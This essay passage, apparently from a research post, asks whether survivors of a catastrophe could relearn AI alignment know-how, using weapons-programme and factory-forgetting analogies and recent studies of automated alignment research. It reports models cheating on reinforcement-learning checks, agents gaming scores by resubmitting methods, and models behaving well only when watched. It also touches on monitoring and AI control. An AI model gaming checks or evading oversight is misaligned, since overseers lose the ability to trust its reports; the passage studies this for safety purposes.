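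NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had faced the difficulties to be expected when anyone starts making a complex material, although retirements had complicated the work, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center argued that poor planning had caused at least as much of the trouble as the lack of trained staff. GAO's dates support this, because the one-year delay in opening the factory almost exactly matches the one-year delay in the first warhead. Fogbank therefore illustrates how lost know-how makes mistakes more likely, but its delays are a poor measure of how long relearning has to take.

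The substitute shows more clearly that being able to make a material is different from being able to trust it. In 2000 NNSA thought the substitute would be cheaper and easier to make than Fogbank. But the computer models of the time were not good enough to show that it would behave exactly as Fogbank did, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had been proved in nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough for Los Alamos to take up the substitute, which it expected to certify by the end of 2009. That allowed almost three years for certification, while NNSA was making good Fogbank again in about a year. Once it was, though, the substitute was no longer urgent.

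### Bombs that returned before their tests and a missile that needed its pensioners

In the same report, GAO also examined the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which NNSA finished on time in November 2008. But the Defense Department doubted whether NNSA had tested the bombs enough under certain conditions, and NNSA agreed to do more tests. It planned to complete them by the end of 2009, by which time all the refurbished bombs would be back in the stockpile.

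The Air Force officer who should have raised the problem earlier lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so. The written requirements didn't help much because some were out of date. NNSA spent time and money testing the bomb under conditions set out in the 1960s, until the military said it no longer needed those tests. Changing the document took another two years. A survivor with an old protocol for testing AI models would also have difficulty knowing which requirements still applied.

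These cases come from a working agency with a large budget, where managers were in a hurry and oversight was poor. They suggest that when a schedule is tight and expertise is thin, people cut back on checking before production, though they don't prove that this always happens.

The W87 warhead refurbishment, which had prompted NNSA's warning to itself, also ran late and over budget, by about two years and more than $300 million. GAO mainly blamed management, but found that restarting neglected factories and training technicians had also caused delays.

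When Raytheon restarted production of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, it could still reach people who had built the missile before. Demand had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, about 20 years after regular production for the US Army ended. Wes Kremer, the head of the company, told Defense One in 2023 that it had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile, and had pulled old test equipment out of warehouses. Even so, Raytheon expected to deliver missiles that the army had ordered in May 2022 no earlier than 2026.

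Raytheon could not simply modernise the line, because changes would have meant redesigning parts of the missile and proving that it still worked. So it built the same missile using the original methods and workers who had made it before. Survivors might make a similar choice with AI by retraining a model whose behaviour people had already studied, instead of designing a new one. That would be safer, but it would work only while the old model met their needs.

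### How fast factories forget

Economists have measured forgetting in industries that keep good production records. A factory usually needs less labour for each unit as it gains experience, and a common formula for this learning curve is

H = A × E^(−b)

H is the labour hours for one unit, A is the hours the first unit took, E is the factory's experience, counted in units made, and b sets the speed of learning. A classic figure for aircraft is that hours fall by 20% every time experience doubles, which makes b about 0.32.

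In the simplest version, experience only grows. To allow for forgetting, economists assume that a fixed share of it fades each month:

E next month = d × E this month + units made this month

Here d is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. Lanier Benkard (2000) used a model of this kind to study how Lockheed built the TriStar airliner, whose labour costs had risen again when production slowed. He estimated that d was about 0.96, which would leave about 61% of the factory's experience after a year.

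An earlier study of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced in the Second World War, put the loss of know-how at about 25% a month, which would leave only 3% after a year. Peter Thompson (2007) reexamined the shipbuilding records with better data and found a loss of roughly 4% to 6% a month. The estimates for ships and aircraft now roughly agree, and both are much lower than the early one.

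Suppose a factory has the experience of 100 aircraft, learns at the 20% rate and loses 4% of that experience a month. If production stops, the formula gives the following results.

| Length of the stoppage | Experience left, in aircraft | Hours for the next aircraft, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61 | 1.2 times as many |
| 3 years | 23 | 1.6 times as many |
| 10 years | Less than 1 | About 4.4 times as many, the same as for the first aircraft |

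Under this formula, a factory that makes one aircraft a month can never have more than 25 aircraft's worth of experience, because at that point it loses as much experience each month as it gains. If training large models works in a similar way, as Hugging Face's account suggests, a society that could do only one run every few years might remain a beginner indefinitely.

The ten-year row goes well beyond the data, since production of neither the airliner nor the ships stopped for that long. The studies also don't show exactly why factories lose the productivity they gained from experience. Workers leave or change jobs, but tools and suppliers change as well. A new workforce with the old drawings and machines would probably do better than the workers who built the first aircraft.

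The curves also measure only how efficiently a factory makes something. An aircraft that takes 1.6 times as many hours to build may be just as safe, or it may contain faults that an experienced inspector would have caught. I know of no comparable curve for inspectors' judgement, and without one nobody can calculate whether assurance fades faster than production skill.

### Recording the people who were about to retire

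American weapons laboratories have tried to preserve know-how before the people who have it leave. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, began filming interviews with retired staff in the 1990s. Los Alamos set up a course called TITANS, in which newcomers spend several years learning weapons science, partly from experienced designers. It also has an archive staffed by librarians, archivists and historians, and *The Vault* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024) describes how its weapons data is being digitised. A later issue of the laboratory's magazine (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) reports that the laboratory is also changing how weapons staff learn.

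It is hard to tell how well any of this has worked. The laboratories still judge the weapons reliable without explosive tests, which is encouraging. But the people making that judgment are the ones whose competence is in question, and there is no full-scale check on them. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, described them as trying to train a new generation "to maintain devices they cannot test". New scientists had to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s, and using a different epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team.

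The nuclear weapons scientists Gusterson describes had the data, modern computers and some of the old designers to ask, and they were still uneasy about changes as small as a new glue. An archive of old evaluation results would probably leave AI safety researchers at least as uncertain, because the models they were judging would differ much more from the old ones.

Interviews can capture only what the expert knows to mention, so they would have missed the Fogbank impurity. Training beside an expert passes on more, but if it takes five to ten years, a laboratory has to start long before the expert retires. In AI, where methods change within two or three years, an apprenticeship that long would teach much that was already obsolete, though the habit of distrusting a convenient result might still be useful.

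The effort also depends on somebody wanting the knowledge to last. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of know-how as one part of permanently dismantling a nuclear weapons complex, along with breaking up its materials and institutions. Like the laboratories, survivors who wanted safe AI would have reason to preserve the know-how. But people who blamed AI for their troubles might gladly let it fade, and might not distinguish between the skills that made AI powerful and those that made it safe.

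### Where warheads and aircraft differ from software

AI software is much easier to preserve than any of these products. A warhead's materials decay, and new parts never quite match the old ones, but survivors with a model's weights and working hardware could run it without relearning how it was made. No weapons programme had that advantage, so the gap between getting a system to work and knowing that it is safe could open much faster in AI.

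Some hardware eventually incorporates its makers' skill, as shared AI code has. Dennis gives the example of a technique for copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it.

The comparison fits better when survivors try to train a new model. They would probably have different chips, software versions and training data, and any of these could cause the same kind of failure as an ingredient that had become too clean. A team that filtered its text more carefully than its predecessors might remove something the old model had needed. This is conjecture, though Hugging Face's code caused a similar accident when it deleted system messages.

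Weapons designers mostly wanted to know whether a weapon would perform as they had predicted, which in AI is closer to measuring capabilities than to checking alignment. Some of their work was more like checking alignment, because they also had to make sure a warhead would not go off by accident. But a warhead is easier to judge than a capable model, which may behave differently when it is being tested.

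## Whether survivors could relearn alignment, with or without AI help

Nobody has ever had to rebuild lost alignment know-how, so the claim that it would take a long time depends on comparisons with lasers, warheads and German universities. Those comparisons could be misleading if people who rebuild powerful AI learn most of alignment along the way.

In a comment on MacAskill's draft, the law professor Peter Salib distinguished how likely survivors are to retain alignment knowledge from how likely they are to rediscover it. He thought some alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning, closely resemble the methods that make AI capable, so survivors who had relearned how to build a superintelligence might be quite likely to know how to align it. He added that this is more plausible if alignment turns out to be easy.

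If Salib is right, the setback to alignment can't be much longer than the setback to capabilities, however many safety researchers die. The argument about lost know-how would apply only to the part of alignment that isn't needed to build a useful model.

### Which alignment methods come with capabilities

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Survivors who wanted to use one would need to relearn post-training, whether or not they cared about safety.

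*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some idea of how far alignment and capability methods overlap. In this work, done partly at Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models and wrote up 1,601 methods. Against sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers use both techniques to make models more helpful. The methods against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) also edited the internal pattern that makes a model refuse, a technique with little use outside safety.

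The agents mostly followed the dominant approach in the literature, so these percentages partly reflect which approach was popular. Nobody has measured the overlap for alignment as a whole, and the middle column below is a judgement.

| Method in use in 2026 | Needed for a useful model? | What alignment needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of good answers | Yes | Deciding which answer is good when honesty and helpfulness conflict |
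| Preference optimisation | Yes | Avoiding a reward for flattery |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Yes | Noticing when a model exploits the checks |
| Training a model to refuse | Partly, for any public service | Knowing which refusals matter most |
| Editing the internal pattern behind refusals | No | Nearly all of it |
| Tests and audits for deception or power seeking | No | Nearly all of it, including whether the model recognises a test |
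| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Partly, for finding faults | Knowing that training the reasoning to look innocent can hide the problem |
| AI control, which is monitoring designed to work even if the model resists it | No | Nearly all of it |

Most of the by-products are ways of changing a model, whereas the methods survivors would have to rediscover separately are mainly ways of checking whether the change worked.

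Chen and colleagues used fairly ordinary training in their experiments and put most of their care into measurement. They measured each failure with three to five benchmarks that tested it in different ways, plus another that the agents never saw. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Survivors who relearned preference optimisation to build a helpful assistant would have no particular reason to build such a set of tests.

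Capabilities methods can also cause the problems that alignment has to fix. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing checks, and a model may learn to pass them by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. So survivors who relearned reinforcement learning would need to relearn how to spot cheating at about the same time. They would probably learn to spot crude cheating, because a model that cheats on programming tests is a bad programmer. They might have less reason to learn to detect a model that behaves well only under observation, because it may be just as useful to them.

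### A small book, a long search and some spare chips

The commenter's claim that the most important AI ideas would fit into a small book was about AI in general, but a result from Chen and colleagues supports it for alignment. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best solution needed about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. At 100 words each, they would fill a long novel. By comparison, the published training of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers.

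A book containing the 2,400 examples would be much less useful than this suggests. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. An automated audit scored each one and rejected any that made another failure significantly worse. The early version had also already received some training on alignment-related data. Survivors with a different model would need the audit more than the examples, because fixing one fault can make another worse. A small book would help capabilities researchers at least as much, because they can check the recipe against their own training results.

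Matt Putz, another commenter on MacAskill's draft, expected survivors to search hard for old records. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced civilisation that had collapsed, and investors could make a fortune by learning which technologies had mattered. He thought people would probably manage even very difficult tasks, such as deciphering old hard drives, especially once their own technology was close to producing advanced AI. He also thought it would be obvious that the earlier civilisation had built something like AGI, which might change how governments treated the technology.

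The profit motive that Putz describes would lead people to capabilities first. An investor would pay for a training recipe, but might not pay for a study of how models hide their intentions. Putz noted that economic growth might be faster the second time because people would know where to invest, and that AI progress might be faster too. Records would then shorten both setbacks. Whether they shortened the alignment setback more would depend on whether a government or charity paid to search for alignment records. A search would also find only what somebody wrote down, and hard drives may be unreadable by then.

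The commenter who thought keeping capabilities knowledge might help assumed that survivors would mainly lack compute. With good methods, they could train fairly capable models on a few surviving chips, which would give alignment researchers realistic systems to study before the chip factories were rebuilt.

This is plausible for the early years of a recovery. But better methods also reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. The compute that large developers needed to reach one fixed score fell 50-fold in under three years. Keeping the knowledge would therefore shorten the setback to capabilities too. Alignment would gain only if researchers used the extra years with good models before someone else used the same knowledge to build a dangerous one.

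### If alignment's difficulty is fixed but unknown

An earlier success might also reassure survivors. If alignment's difficulty is fixed but unknown, like a coin that has either two heads or two tails, one success would remove the risk from a second attempt. This could be true if, for example, enough data always solves alignment and we don't know it yet. Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between risk and uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe.

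Another commenter pointed out that most real cases are mixtures of chance and ignorance, since people can give some weight to several levels of chance. Ordinary probability theory then gives the risk of a second attempt after a first success:

second risk = m − v / (1 − m)

Here m is the average of the risk levels people consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is, and v is the variance, a measure of how widely those levels spread around the average. If everyone is sure of the risk level, v is zero and a success doesn't change the estimated risk. The wider the spread, the more a success lowers it. All three sets of beliefs below imply a 10% risk on the first attempt.

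| Belief before the first attempt | Risk of the second attempt after a success |
|---|---|
| The risk is 10% every time | 10% |
| The risk is probably 2%, with a 10% chance that it is 82% | 3.6% |
| The methods probably always work, with a 10% chance that they always fail | 0% |

MacAskill added that pandemics seem more like chance than alignment does, so they become comparatively more important.

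The formula holds only if the second attempt resembles the first. Suppose the last row is correct and the methods always work when experienced people apply them, but newcomers misapply them one time in five. The second attempt then carries a 20% risk, even though the methods are no longer in doubt. Losing know-how can therefore bring back a risk that an earlier success had removed.

The argument also depends on survivors having a success to learn from. Developers have made models that mostly behave well, but nobody has aligned a superintelligence. A catastrophe in the next few years would leave survivors with little evidence about whether current methods work on one.

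### AI agents that do alignment research

If AI systems can now do alignment research, survivors might not need to relearn it themselves. The most direct test is by Chen and colleagues, whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the score with the others. The best methods reduced all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

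Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point made no difference.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it was luck, and researchers at the leading companies might have done better than the volunteers. The agents also needed watching, since a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

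The tests in which researchers took resources away from the agents may matter more for survivors. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 29.4% with it. Losing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, but the result suggests that a good offline archive would be useful to an AI researcher.

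Anthropic also reports that Claude writes most of the company's code. The share is 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*. Both figures cover code, so they give little idea of how much alignment research Claude could do without people to direct it.

Claude Opus 4.8 did badly when it had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper and rented chips. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

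The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its own automatic reviews kept rejecting the draft, and it responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The reviews included many of the faults that the human experts found, but gave them no more weight than minor complaints.

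The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. Newer models may do better, but the failure was in research taste, which seemed the hardest part of safety know-how to replace.

### Whether models are acquiring research taste

Newer results on research taste differ greatly depending on how it was measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research problems. The model chose the experiments, and a separate AI agent ran them. The study measured how much computing a model needed to match the best of at least two human experts on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This skill would be valuable to survivors with few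 chips.

The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring the compute they used, rose steadily but doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that were easy to check and gave quick feedback, so the result is weak evidence about problems where it takes weeks to learn whether a choice was good.

Models do much worse when their ideas are compared with what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, asked for research proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of them with work published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching ideas. They found the topics that researchers were pursuing but seldom the concrete approaches. Survivors would be in a similar position, with an archive that stops at a certain date.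 However, a proposal can be good even if nobody pursued it, so 18% probably understates the models' taste.

Teams of agents may not help either. In *rTaste* (2026), the experiments proposed by a team of agents running on one model were, on average, not measurably better than those proposed by a single agent. Copies of one model presumably miss the same things, so a hundred of them would be a poor substitute for a safety team whose members disagree.

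Experts could also try to store their research taste in a model before a disaster. *TIGER* (2026) trains a small open model on one researcher's ratings of ideas, so that it proposes ideas the researcher would like. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses public leaderboards to train small models to predict which of two ideas will score better. The first approach also preserves the researcher's mistakes, and the second needs leaderboards, which alignment often lacks.

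### Both kinds of know-how in the same weights

One commenter on MacAskill's draft thought that a very small number of AI systems could hold the tacit expertise of nearly every field. Pandemics can't kill these systems, and anyone with access can copy them exactly. If they can do alignment research and capabilities research about equally well, a surviving copy would preserve both kinds of know-how, and losing every copy would lose both. Safety know-how would no longer depend on a few hundred people in two cities, which would remove much of the reason to expect a catastrophe to set back alignment more than capabilities.

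AI agents also write down more of their research than humans do. Chen and colleagues required each agent to document its method before seeing the score, and a monitor rejected any document that lacked a detail needed to repeat the work. Economists have argued that much know-how goes unwritten only because an expert's time is expensive. An agent cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers received $150, so developers could afford to record the failures that published papers leave out.

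The best models have closed weights, though. Open models trail them by months, and the full-size versions need many chips. A few survivors with a capable model could still do a great deal. According to The Next Web, Anthropic described a future in which humans still set the direction of research and 100-person companies do the work of 100,000-person organisations.

But help from an old model would speed up capabilities work too, and survivors could check that work much more easily. They would soon notice if the old model had recommended a bad training method, but not if it had wrongly reported that the new model was honest. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people chose the failures, validated the benchmarks and kept one benchmark hidden. Survivors could reuse the public code, but they would need to update the tests as models improved, and a new kind of failure would have no benchmark.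 Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and others, who consider automated research dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would let an AI's errors pass.

Anthropic has a similar worry about AI systems that design their own successors. The Decoder reports that the company is "least certain" whether developers could solve alignment in that case, because rare faults could become more frequent and less understood with each generation. A few dozen survivors who relied on one old model to train and test the next would be much less likely to notice such faults than Anthropic, which has hundreds of people who might. A fault in the old model could also affect both the training and the test.

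The growing use of AI in research may also change which disasters destroy the most know-how. If AI agents run most experiments, fewer people will learn to run them, and the remaining researchers may mainly know how to supervise. A pandemic would then destroy less know-how than it would have in 2024. An electromagnetic pulse that wrecked the data centres but spared every researcher would destroy more, because the survivors would have lost the agents and might never have learned to do the work themselves.
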